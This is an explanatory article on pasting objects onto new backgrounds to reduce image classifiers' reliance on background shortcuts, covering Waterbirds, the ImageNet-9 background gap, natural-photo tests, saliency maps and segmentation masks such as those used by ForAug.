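# Pasting objects onto new backgrounds to stop image classifiers relying on the background

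## Background shortcuts and what a background swap changes

A background swap creates extra training data for an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Researchers cut the labelled object out of one photograph, paste it onto the background of another and keep the object's label. They do this because classifiers trained on ordinary photographs often learn an object's usual scene, along with the object or instead of it, and then fail when the object appears elsewhere.

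The foreground is the set of pixels that belong to the labelled object, and the background is every other pixel. A mask marks each pixel, or each small patch of pixels, as one or the other. The picture made by pasting the foreground onto a new background is a composite, and the photograph that supplies the new background is the donor image. Donor images usually contain an object of their own, so whoever makes the composite normally removes that object first and fills the hole, a step called infilling. Infilling can use a simple pixel rule, such as using an average colour, or a generative inpainting model, which paints in plausible scenery.

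### Why a classifier learns the grass

In the standard example, *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed that recognition software identified cows on Alpine pastures but missed or misclassified them on beaches. For one beach picture, the software returned labels such as "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. For another, the closest label was "mammal".

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) presents a thought experiment about telling cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most of camels show desert, so a network can do very well on its training images by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

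Ordinary training gives the network no reason to do otherwise. It searches for the classifier f with the lowest average loss on the n training images,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, and the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the classifier gives the correct label less probability. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. The formula contains images and labels and no statement of what makes a cow a cow. Any feature that lowers the average will do.

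A correlation between a feature and the label is spurious if it holds in the training data but does not come from what makes the label true. It becomes a shortcut when a trained model uses it to predict. Which correlations count as spurious depends on the task, as the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out. For example, a classifier meant to recognise habitats should rely on the grass in a photo of a cow in a field, not on the cow.

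Shortcuts are easy to miss because researchers usually split one collection of photographs at random into a training set and a test set, so cows appear with grass in both. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing when the shapes were in different places.

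It is less obvious why a classifier would use the background when the object alone is enough to identify the class. One older explanation is that the object often isn't enough. If the cow is a brown smudge in the distance, the grass adds information. Another explanation is that networks tend to learn simple features, and a patch of green is simpler than the outline of a cow. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) identifies two mechanisms that produce the shortcut in linear classifiers even without these conditions.

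The first mechanism arises early in training. Suppose the background agrees with the label in a fraction p of the images. At the start every image has about the same loss, so the first updates count all images about equally and change the weight on the background in proportion to p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. This is 0.9 at p = 0.95 and zero at p = 0.5. Later updates can undo this change, but they shrink as the loss falls, and the background's influence relative to the object's fades only about as fast as 1/ln t, where t is training time.

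In the second mechanism, long training drives a linear classifier towards the smallest weights that separate the classes. Separating more images by their objects takes larger weights, so the classifier can keep its weights smaller by using the background for most images and object features only for the few exceptions.

Nagarajan and colleagues proved these results for linear models and checked them in neural networks on small images. In one test, they started with a balanced dataset and duplicated the images in which the spurious feature matched the label until these outnumbered the rest ten to one. The network then relied more on the spurious feature, even though the duplicates added no new information. In the theory, both effects weaken as the correlation weakens, which is a good argument for changing the data rather than the training procedure.

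### The causal picture

Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, represented the situation as a causal graph. Object features and background features both affect the image, but only the object features are directly linked to the label. A hidden common cause links the label to the background. Their example of such a cause is the country where the photographer was working. In Switzerland, a photo is more likely to show a cow than a camel, and the background is more likely to be a green pasture than a desert. This common cause makes the background predictive of the label, even though the background has no effect on the label.

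*Decompose-and-Compose* (Hosseini Noohdani et al., 2024) gives much the same graph and describes the hidden cause as mainly sample selection bias, meaning that the way people collected the pictures favoured some combinations. The only difference is that the object produces the label, whereas Ilse and colleagues have the label produce the object's features. A swap works the same way under both graphs because it changes only the background.

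*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. Waterbirds spend more time on water than other birds do, so even a perfectly random sample of bird photographs would show that correlation. A photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures reflects how the pictures were collected. The water and the signature are both in the background, so swapping the background breaks both correlations.

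To break the link in reality, somebody would have to walk a cow into a desert and photograph it. Ilse and colleagues argued that editing existing pictures can replace such an intervention under one condition: editing the finished picture must give the same result as changing the background features before the picture existed. In symbols,

aug(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(do(h_d), h_y),

where f is the process that turns background features h_d and object features h_y into an image, aug is the edit, and do(h_d) means that someone sets the background features from outside.

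A composite meets this condition only roughly. A real cow in a desert would have desert light on its flank and cast a shadow on the sand, but a pasted cow has neither. Cutting and pasting can also leave compositing artifacts, which ordinary photographs lack and a network might learn. Ilse and colleagues, who worked with edits such as colour changes and rotations, conceded that in practice there is usually no way to check that an edit has changed every background feature, and that an edit may also change object features.

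### From a joint distribution to a product

Ordinary photographs come from a joint distribution P(O, B), which gives the frequency of every pairing of object O and background B. Pasting an object from one randomly chosen image onto the background of another, chosen independently, produces composites that follow the distribution P(O)P(B).

A background swap changes which objects appear with which backgrounds, but not how often each object or each background appears. The data still contain the same proportions of cows, pastures and deserts. The swap makes object and background independent, and because the object determines the label, the label is also independent of the background: P(Y | B) = P(Y), where Y is the label and B is the background.

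In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) studied the case of two classes and two kinds of background. They proved that when label and background are independent, which they call the unconfounded distribution, the best possible predictor uses only the object. Its expected loss also stays the same however the link between label and background shifts later. The proof requires that the image preserve all the information about the object. It describes the ideal predictor, and a real network trained on a finite number of composites may fall short of it.

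### A worked example: Waterbirds

Waterbirds is the most common test case for background shortcuts. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it with the same cutting and pasting that a background swap uses, to create a correlation of known strength between bird type and background. They took bird photographs from the CUB dataset, which includes a pixel-level mask for every bird, and sorted the species into waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) and landbirds (all others). They then pasted each bird onto a water scene (ocean or natural lake) or a land scene (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from a second dataset, Places.

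In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. In the validation and test sets, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds, so there are enough examples of the rare combinations to measure performance on them.

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) lists the four training counts. The other two columns in the table are calculated from these counts.

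| Combination | Training images | Expected number after independent recombination | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,729 | 0.78 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 953 | 5.18 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 825 | 14.73 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 288 | 0.27 |

A rule that labels an image "waterbird" whenever the background is water, and "landbird" otherwise, is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. But it is wrong on every image in the two rare combinations of class and background. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the combination where it does worst, is therefore zero. Real networks do better than this on their worst group, but still worse than they do on average. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

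The background-only rule works because the background strongly predicts the label. Of the 1,241 training images with water, 1,057 (85.2%) show a waterbird, compared with 56 of the 3,554 with land (1.6%). Recombining birds and backgrounds independently makes the chance of a waterbird 23.2% on either background, which is the share of waterbirds in the training set. The background-only rule then scores 62.9%, lower than the 76.8% from answering "landbird" every time.

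Reweighting the existing images is another way to reach the product distribution, without recombination. Makar and colleagues weight each image by P(Y)P(B)/P(Y, B), where B here stands for the kind of background. The last column of the table gives these weights. Each of the 56 photographs of waterbirds on land counts almost fifteen times, so together they make up 17% of the total weight. Estimates that depend so heavily on a few images vary a lot from sample to sample, which is partly why Makar and colleagues add a further penalty during training.

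Reweighting also needs at least some examples of every combination, because weights have no effect on a group with no images. A swap can put any of the 1,113 waterbirds on any of the 3,554 land backgrounds, even if the original data contained no waterbird on land. It needs the masks, but not labels that say which backgrounds are water and which are land.

Roder and Schweighofer compared three ways of drawing the new background: from the whole pool, from a randomly chosen background type, and from the images of a randomly chosen class. All three make label and background independent, because the draw doesn't depend on the bird in the foreground. Only the first keeps the original distribution of backgrounds. The other two raise the share of water scenes from 26% to about 50%. Accuracy differed only modestly among the three.

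Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues always take the donor image from a different class. With the Waterbirds counts, about 95% of the waterbird composites would show land and about 95% of the landbird composites would show water. A network trained only on these composites could still rely on the background, by associating land with waterbirds and water with landbirds. If the composites are mixed one to one with the original images, the two opposite correlations nearly cancel. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues train on both, but they build composites only from images on which the model's loss is already low, and the mixture depends on how they weight the originals and the composites.

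### Changing the background or removing the object

A mask allows two opposite edits. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, used both. Let x be the image, r a mask with the value 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and x̂ the new pixel values. The first edit keeps the object and replaces the background:

r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x̂,

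where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The label stays. The second edit keeps the background and replaces the object:

(1 − r) ⊙ x + r ⊙ x̂.

The result is an image with the object removed. Its original label, y, no longer applies, so Chang and colleagues label it "not y".

They call the first kind of image factual and the second counterfactual. The names can mislead, because both kinds show something that never happened. The first shows the cow as it might have looked somewhere else, and the second shows the pasture as it might have looked without the cow. The classifier should give the same answer when a composite puts the object on a new background, but it is penalised for giving that answer when the object is removed and only the background is left.

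"Not y" also gives the classifier less information than a label. With nine classes, it rules out one and leaves eight possible. But with only two classes, "not waterbird" means "landbird", so an image of an empty lake becomes a training example for landbirds.

### What the method assumes

The method assumes first that the object can be separated from the rest of the picture. Roder and Schweighofer state this formally, with a mask of zeros and ones that splits each image into a foreground that determines the label and a background that determines the spurious attribute. Photographs don't always divide this way. For example, a duck's reflection is part of the background but still shows the duck, and the duck's breast is part of the foreground but is tinted by blue light from the lake.

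The label must also depend on the object alone. If the task were to say whether a bird is in its usual habitat, a swap would change the correct answer but keep the old label. Labels also become ambiguous when the new background still contains its own object. An image with a pasted dog and a leftover cat has no single correct label. *ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier copy-and-paste methods for this ambiguity.

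Finally, a background swap helps only when the misleading cue lies outside the object. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues distinguish spurious parts of an image, such as the background, from spurious attributes of the object itself, such as the colour of a handwritten digit when colour correlates with the digit's value. A swap doesn't change the object's attributes, so if every cow in the training set is brown, every cow in the composites will be brown too.

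### An early use in classification

Pasting objects into new scenes first became common in object detection and segmentation, where datasets already mark the position of each object. Dundar and Garcia-Dorado were early to apply it to classification, in *Context Augmentation for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017). They took 500 training images from STL-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and cut out the objects by hand because automatic segmentation worked badly on 96-by-96-pixel images. They filled the holes with matching patches from the same image and trained a four-layer network on recombinations of objects and backgrounds.

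The network classified 47.4% of the ordinary test images correctly when trained on the 500 originals, and 31.3% when trained on only the filled backgrounds, without the objects. Guessing would give 10%. Pairing each object with backgrounds from its own class raised accuracy to 54.4%. Pairing every object with every background, 250,000 combinations in all, gave 48.5%.

The difference between the last two figures suggests how much accuracy is lost when training makes the background independent of the object but the test images keep the usual correlation. The test images were ordinary photographs, with planes in the sky and ships on the water, so a network that had learned to use the scene had an advantage. Training on fully recombined images removed that advantage but still gave slightly better results than training on the originals, which Dundar and Garcia-Dorado attribute to the greater variety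 of examples. They did not test on objects in unusual places, where a network that ignores the scene should gain most.

Newer versions cut out the objects automatically. Nauen and colleagues use ready-made segmentation and inpainting models to split each image into an object and a neutral background, then recombine objects and backgrounds in every pass through the training data. Roder and Schweighofer train a small detector on a few hundred images with rough patch-level masks and use it to find the objects in the remaining images.

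## Measuring how much a classifier relies on the background

It makes sense to check whether a classifier uses the background at all before swapping backgrounds in its training data. Researchers usually do this by putting each object in the test images on a different background and counting the extra mistakes. It is hard to rule out other causes of these mistakes, because a badly cut-out object may confuse a classifier on any background.

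### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) introduced the best-known test, ImageNet-9, in *Noise or Signal*. They grouped related classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They kept only images with exactly one bounding box, a rectangle an annotator drew around the object. This left each class with 5,045 training and 450 test images.

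ImageNet has no pixel-level masks, so Xiao and colleagues cut out the objects with GrabCut, an older segmentation algorithm, and removed the worst cut-outs from the test set by hand. They made backgrounds without objects by covering each object with copies of a strip from elsewhere in the same picture. They avoided neural inpainting because it could add class information, for example by filling a hole in a flower with an insect.

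These pieces give seven edited versions of the original images.

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Bounding box filled with black | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Bounding box filled with tiled background | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Object's outline filled with black | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From a random image of the same class |
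| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a random image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From a random image of the next class in a fixed order |

If a classifier does worse on Mixed-Rand than on the original photographs, the new backgrounds may not be the reason. GrabCut leaves rough edges and small traces of the old background around the object, and either could cause errors. Mixed-Same images have the same flaws because the same procedure produces them. The two sets differ only in whether the background matches the object's class, so the difference between them isolates the effect of the background:

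background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on an enlarged version of the nine-class data. It correctly classified 96.3% of the original test images, 89.9% of the Mixed-Same images and 75.6% of the Mixed-Rand images. Its background gap is 89.9 − 75.6 = 14.3 points. Comparing Mixed-Rand with the original images instead would give 20.7 points, but the network loses 6.4 of those even when the new background comes from the right class.

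A classifier can have a small gap and still rely on the background. Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on Mixed-Next images, in which every object has the next class's background. It scored 48.5% on Mixed-Same and 53.3% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of −4.8 points. It reached 78.1% on Mixed-Next, so it had learned to associate each class with the next class's background.

The gap can also be large for a network trained without full backgrounds. It was 11.8 points for the network trained on Only-FG images, which show objects on black. Traces of background around the cut-outs may explain part of this, since the network could learn from them which colours and textures go with which class.

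A second test uses backgrounds alone. The ResNet-50 with the 14.3-point gap named the missing object's class in 43.6% of Only-BG-T images, compared with 11.1% from guessing. The network trained on Mixed-Next did so in only 8.2%, which is below chance and so another sign that it used the background to pick the wrong class.

### Average and worst-case backgrounds

In 2020, Xiao and colleagues measured gaps of 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine-class data and 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet. ResNet-50 had a gap of 14.3 points with the nine-class data and 6.0 with ImageNet. They tested two possible reasons for the difference but left the question open. Training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more images of the same classes hardly changed it. Only training on Mixed-Rand images brought the gap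 well below that of the ImageNet networks.

They also looked for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's class. One background from the insect class made the classifier label up to 52% of non-insect objects as insects. Because the 87.5% figure comes from a search over many backgrounds, it is not a good estimate of how often a classifier would fail on a randomly chosen one.

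Such a search also gives every classifier a different test, which makes their scores hard to compare. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, instead fixed one background type for each of eight object types. Li used 20 of 40 ImageNet classifiers to find the hardest of the 40,320 possible pairings, then tested it on the other 20 with new photographs. Mean accuracy was 50.3% on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one.

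To control for artifacts, Li pasted each object back onto its own photograph. The comparison covers only the 14 classifiers whose number of correct answers changed by at most 8 out of 800 after this edit. Most of the loss in accuracy came from a few object types, especially aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. When Li removed those objects and backgrounds, the hardest remaining pairing lowered accuracy by only 3.0 points.

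Rarity alone doesn't explain these failures. Buildings appear in 37% of the aeroplane photographs in COCO, the source of the pictures, while the sea appears in 2% of the truck photographs. Some backgrounds may make an object harder to see, which is a different problem from the classifier learning to associate a scene with a class.

### Newer models on ImageNet-9

A 1,000-class classifier's predictions must be converted to nine classes for the nine-class test. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) does this by adding up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes that belong to each broad class.

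In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) tested several newer networks, including two sizes of DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns from unlabelled images. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them together. The team also tested its own system, iFAM, which selects the patches that seem to belong to the object and then classifies the image from those patches only.

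*LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares three image encoders trained on images and text with different objectives. Each encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, and a linear classifier trained on the original ImageNet-9 images predicts the class from those numbers. The gaps for these encoders in the table are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Source | Model | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
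| Xiao and colleagues | ResNet-50, nine-class training | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 |
| Xiao and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet training | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |
| Aniraj and colleagues | DINOv2, base size | 93.1 | 87.1 | 6.0 |
| Aniraj and colleagues | DINOv2, large size | 95.5 | 90.2 | 5.3 |
| Aniraj and colleagues | iFAM | 93.5 | 91.1 | 2.4 |
| *LeVLJEPA* | InfoNCE encoder | 89.4 | 77.3 | 12.1 |
| *LeVLJEPA* | SigLIP encoder | 89.4 | 78.4 | 11.1 |
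| *LeVLJEPA* | LeVLJEPA encoder | 91.0 | 79.8 | 11.3 |

Newer networks are more accurate on every kind of background, but the gap remains. The base-size DINOv2 has the same gap as the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 of 2020. A mismatched background raises DINOv2's error rate from 6.9% to 12.9% and the ResNet-50's from 17.7% to 23.7%, so the proportional increase is larger for DINOv2. Aniraj and colleagues found that DINOv2 had a larger gap than networks trained only on ImageNet with modern recipes, so more elaborate pretraining doesn't necessarily help.

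The 11- to 12-point gaps in *LeVLJEPA* aren't directly comparable with the DINOv2 figures because the linear classifiers were trained on the nine broad classes. Classifiers trained that way already had larger gaps in 2020.

### CounterAnimal and natural photographs

CounterAnimal, a dataset from 2024, uses unedited photographs of animals, which avoids the doubt about artifacts that composites always leave. *SwordBench* (2026) describes the dataset as having a common set, with animals in their usual surroundings, and an uncommon set, with pictures such as polar bears on grass. The dataset's creators designed it for CLIP, a family of models that learn to match images with text and can classify pictures without further training. CLIP models did well on the common set and much worse on the uncommon one.

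The drop is harder to interpret than the background gap because the images being compared show different animals. Animals in unusual places may be smaller, partly hidden or in an odd pose. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) also objects that the dataset's creators used CLIP's own accuracy to divide the images into easy and hard sets. A drop in accuracy therefore need not come from the background.

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tests this by replacing the backgrounds with grey and cropping the image around the animal. For two large CLIP models, the differences between the common and uncommon sets were still about 10 and 6 points, so they can't be due only to the background. CounterAnimal is a useful check under natural conditions, but its raw score overstates background reliance for at least some models.

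*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses the photographs in a more controlled way. It pairs similar animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, and trains a classifier on pictures that show each species in only one setting, for example one on snow and the other on grass. The test set includes the reverse combinations.

### Reassigned and unseen backgrounds

Reversing the training combinations of objects and backgrounds puts each object on a familiar background associated with the wrong class. A test could also use kinds of backgrounds that never appeared in training. Both tests break the link between background and label, but the first measures how much familiar backgrounds mislead the classifier, while the second measures how well it recognizes objects on unfamiliar ones.

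Hidayat's bachelor's thesis, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2026), compared the two in a small artificial task. Hidayat pasted handwritten digits as black silhouettes onto small photographs. In training, each digit had its own set of backgrounds, so the background alone was enough to identify it. One test put digits on backgrounds that had belonged to other digits, and another used photographs the network had never seen.

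With four backgrounds per digit, a single small network got 37.5% right on the reassigned backgrounds and 45.7% on the unseen ones. A group of eight networks with averaged predictions got 42.1% and 67.6%. Familiar but misleading backgrounds therefore caused more errors than unfamiliar ones. The digits themselves were clear enough to classify, since a network trained and tested without backgrounds got about 94% right.

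Errors on reassigned backgrounds are easier to attribute to reliance on the background, because every background was already in the training set. A low score on unseen backgrounds may come from losing the useful cue or from the unfamiliar pixels. But unseen backgrounds are closer to the conditions a classifier meets when someone uses it in a new place.

With reassigned backgrounds, researchers can also count how often the prediction matches the background's class, which Hidayat calls the background-follow rate. With eight backgrounds per digit, it was 26.9% for a single network and 16.3% for the group of eight. The group's accuracy was 88.4%, which adds up with the 16.3% to more than 100%, so some test images must have kept a background from their own class. A classifier that ignored the background would therefore still have a rate above zero. The rate also misses errors in which the background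 pushes the prediction towards a third class.

Mixed-Next is the version of ImageNet-9 that reassigns backgrounds systematically. The ResNet-50 with the 14.3-point gap scored 71.2% on Mixed-Next, 4.4 points below its score on Mixed-Rand.

Some mismatches are also worse than others. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, ranked backgrounds by how different their original class is from the object's class. They measured this with the weights that ImageNet classifiers use in their last layer. If uᵢ and uⱼ are the weights for classes i and j, the distance is

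D(i, j) = 1 − cos(uᵢ, uⱼ),

which they rescaled and averaged over ten classifiers. They then pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds at different distances. In all 35 models they tested, accuracy fell as the distance grew, by about 9 to 19 points from the nearest backgrounds to the farthest.

Using this measure to test classifiers could be circular, because the measure itself comes from classifiers. Bersch and colleagues found the same decline in accuracy with distances based on separately pretrained networks, but different curves with distances based on text or on WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. The result therefore applies to classes that look different to a classifier, not to every definition of an unusual scene. The decline is also an average, and accuracy rose with distance on some backgrounds, more often human-made settings than natural ones.

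### Object size and position

A single gap for a whole dataset can hide large differences between images. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) measured how background reliance depends on the object's size and position. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs as rectangles and filled the holes with an inpainting model. They then pasted the objects at three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner, onto either their own background or that of a random image.

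The table gives the results for ConvNeXt-Base, the strongest network in the comparison, which classifies 85.9% of ordinary ImageNet test images correctly. The differences are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Share of image area | Position | Own background | Random background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Centre | 79.8 | 67.4 | 12.4 |
| 1/4 | Corner | 76.5 | 60.9 | 15.6 |
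| 9/64 | Centre | 74.4 | 50.8 | 23.6 |
| 9/64 | Corner | 70.1 | 46.5 | 23.6 |
| 1/16 | Centre | 59.6 | 20.2 | 39.5 |
| 1/16 | Corner | 50.1 | 15.0 | 35.2 |

Small objects are harder to recognise on any background, and much more so on a random one. When the object is in the centre of the image, shrinking it from a quarter of the image to a sixteenth more than triples the difference in accuracy between random and non-random backgrounds. Moving the object to the corner lowers accuracy on both, but doesn't consistently widen the difference.

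Position matters more when the background is strongly linked to another class. In a second version of the test, Fatima and colleagues put dogs and turtles on backgrounds from classes such as volleyball and snorkel, which ConvNeXt-Base often recognised from the background alone. For objects covering a quarter of the image, accuracy on these backgrounds was 45.4% in the centre and 17.0% in the corner. When the same objects were on their own backgrounds, accuracy was 83.2% in the centre and 79.8% in the corner.

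These results fit an earlier finding. *Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) collected 15 ImageNet classes with strong misleading cues and found that their objects were smaller and less centred than those in a comparison dataset. Fatima and colleagues estimate that the average ImageNet object fills about half the picture. A test built from such pictures may therefore understate how much classifiers rely on the background in uses where objects are small or off-centre, such as wildlife cameras.

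One weakness of the *Corner Cases* images is that their rectangular crops include some of the old background. Fatima and colleagues also tried masks that follow the object's outline, but these gave lower accuracy in most cases. They attribute this to poor masks for small and thin objects.

### What saliency maps can and cannot show

A saliency map is a heat map of the image regions that seem to matter for a prediction. Class-activation maps are saliency maps that estimate how much each region contributes to the score for a given class. Fatima and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a common class-activation method, to examine an image of a stick insect that a network had mistaken for a whiptail lizard. The map suggested that the network had relied on the outdoor scene, which resembled the usual surroundings of whiptails in the training data.

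Such maps help find possible shortcuts because they work on single images and require no image editing. Researchers can also turn them into a score. *Hard ImageNet Dataset*, the website for Moayeri and colleagues' data, defines saliency alignment as the overlap between the Grad-CAM region and the object's mask, divided by the total area the two cover. A low score means that much of the highlighted area is outside the object or that the map misses much of the object.

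But a bright patch in the background doesn't always mean that the network used the background. Deep layers combine information from across the image, so the values at a background location may describe the object. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) found that two vision transformers predicted the correct class from background regions in about 90% of images. With the object hidden, this fell to between 36% and 38%, so much of the apparent evidence in the background had come from the object.

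A map that highlights the object can also mislead. Bersch and colleagues found that a vision transformer sometimes misclassified an image even when many patches predicted the object's class.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied how the influence of a cue spreads inside a network. They ran each image through a classifier twice, once unchanged and once with a cue, such as the background, removed or replaced. Then they went back to the first run and, at one layer at a time, replaced the internal values at the cue's location with those from the second run. The share of the cue's effect that this undoes at layer l is

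W_l = (z(x) − z_l) / (z(x) − z(x′)),

where x is the original image, x′ is the image without the cue, z is the score for the class originally predicted and z_l is that score after the replacement. A value of 1 means that the replacement removes the whole effect, and 0 means that it removes none.

In early layers, replacing the values at the cue's location usually removed the cue's influence. In later layers it didn't, because the influence no longer depended on that location. Wang and Lu call this evidence lock-in. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, a dataset with misleading backgrounds and objects, it occurred in 86% to 93% of the cases they examined, typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network. They included only cases in which removing the cue clearly lowered the score, so these percentages don't measure how common background reliance is.

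In the paper's subtitle, "keep using visual cues after they are removed" refers to removal inside the network. Editing the image before the network processes it still removes the cue's effect, so background swaps remain a valid test. A saliency map, however, may keep highlighting a cue's location after that location has stopped controlling the prediction.

The same spread of information makes hiding the background less effective late in the network. Aniraj and colleagues compared masking at the input with masking deep features on images of 200 bird species with misleading backgrounds, using masks from a supervised segmentation model. Accuracy was 88.8% with the background hidden at the input and 74.8% with the mask applied to deep features. On ordinary bird photographs, the two approaches differed by less than one percentage point.

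## Cutting out the object with segmentation masks

A background swap uses the mask to cut out the object and to mark the hole that needs filling, so a bad mask can spoil both the cut-out and the background.

### What masks cost

People draw the most precise masks, but they are slow. In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) timed annotators as they outlined every example of a named food or drink in a photograph, which took 236 seconds on average when the item was present. It took 205 seconds when annotators started from a model's draft masks, and 152 when other models checked the drafts first and people corrected only the bad ones. At 236 seconds per image, masking ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take about 84,000 hours. A single horse is probably quicker to outline than every example of an unfamiliar dish, but the total would still be very large.

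Bounding boxes are quicker to draw than masks, and GrabCut can turn them into rough masks. It treats everything outside the box as background, then uses the colours inside and outside to estimate where the object ends. Xiao and colleagues dropped the images on which the software failed, but some of the remaining cut-outs were bad, and some of those missed the object entirely. They removed bad cut-outs only from the test set, so networks trained on their composites probably saw some of these errors.

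Xiao and colleagues cut out objects along the GrabCut outline but erased the whole box to make new backgrounds. A hole in the shape of the object can reveal what was there. Their ResNet-50 with the 14.3-point background gap predicted the missing object's class in 55.8% of images when only the area inside the outline was black, and in 34.0% when the whole box was black. Part of the difference may come from the extra background left visible around the outline.

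Text-prompted segmentation models can mask an object given only its name. Nauen and colleagues used Grounded SAM, which combines two models. Grounding DINO draws boxes around the objects a phrase describes, and the Segment Anything Model (SAM) turns each box into a mask. Meta released SAM 3 in 2025. This model, with about 850 million parameters, takes a short noun phrase and returns a mask for every matching object.

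Carion and colleagues found that SAM 3 reached 74% of the human score on their own benchmark. This score combines judging whether the object is present with fitting the mask to it. Fitting the mask matters more in a background swap, because we already know from the image's label that the object is present. SAM 3 scored 65.9 on mask fit alone, which is 86% of the human score of 77.0.

The table compares these sources with the small detector of Roder and Schweighofer, which learns from rough hand labels. Class-activation maps are another source and need no mask labels.

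| Source | Cost | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Human outlines | 236 seconds per image in the test by Carion and colleagues | Follows the object's edge |
| Boxes and GrabCut | One hand-drawn box per image | Rough edges and some complete failures |
| Grounded SAM, as used by Nauen and colleagues | About 240 GPU-hours for ImageNet, including infilling | 91.0% of the mask area is inside the annotated boxes |
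| Small detector of Roder and Schweighofer | Just over four hours of labelling for Waterbirds | Edges follow a grid of 16 by 16 patches |

### How ForAug chooses a mask

ForAug, the method of Nauen and colleagues, builds its segmentation prompts from the class label. For an image of a sorrel, a reddish-brown horse, the prompt is "a sorrel, a type of horse". The broader word comes from WordNet and helps when the class name is rare. Further prompts move up the WordNet hierarchy one level at a time, from sorrel to horse to equine, and produce up to three masks per image. ForAug merges masks if their shared area is at least 90% of the total area they cover.

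Nauen and colleagues tested the broader prompts on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Compared with using the class name alone, the broader prompts raised accuracy from 71.2% to 72.9% for one vision transformer and from 65.5% to 66.4% for a smaller one. The smaller model's gain is about as large as the variation between training runs.

ForAug then cuts out the object with each candidate mask, fills the hole and scores the resulting pair of images:

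score = ln p(fg) + ln(1 − p(bg)) + λ ln(1 − |s − ε|).

Here p(fg) is the average probability that six classifiers assign to the correct class when given the cut-out on grey, and p(bg) is the same average for the filled background. The ratio s is the cut-out's pixel count divided by that of the filled background, which is the same size as the original photograph. Nauen and colleagues set λ to 2 and ε to 0.1 after a search on examples they had annotated by hand.

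The score is highest when the classifiers recognise the cut-out but not the background, and the object fills about a tenth of the image. Suppose one mask follows a horse closely and another also includes much of the meadow. The values of p and s below are invented.

| | Horse only | Horse and meadow |
|---|---|---|
| p(fg) | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| p(bg) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| s | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| ln p(fg) | −0.22 | −0.11 |
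| ln(1 − p(bg)) | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| 2 ln(1 − \|s − 0.1\|) | −0.33 | −1.39 |
| Score | −0.65 | −1.54 |

ForAug would keep the first mask. Without the size term, it would keep the second, because including the meadow makes the cut-out easier to recognise and the remaining background harder to recognise. A mask that left the horse's hindquarters in the background would score badly on the second term, which would fall to −1.20 if the classifiers still gave the background a 70% chance of being a sorrel.

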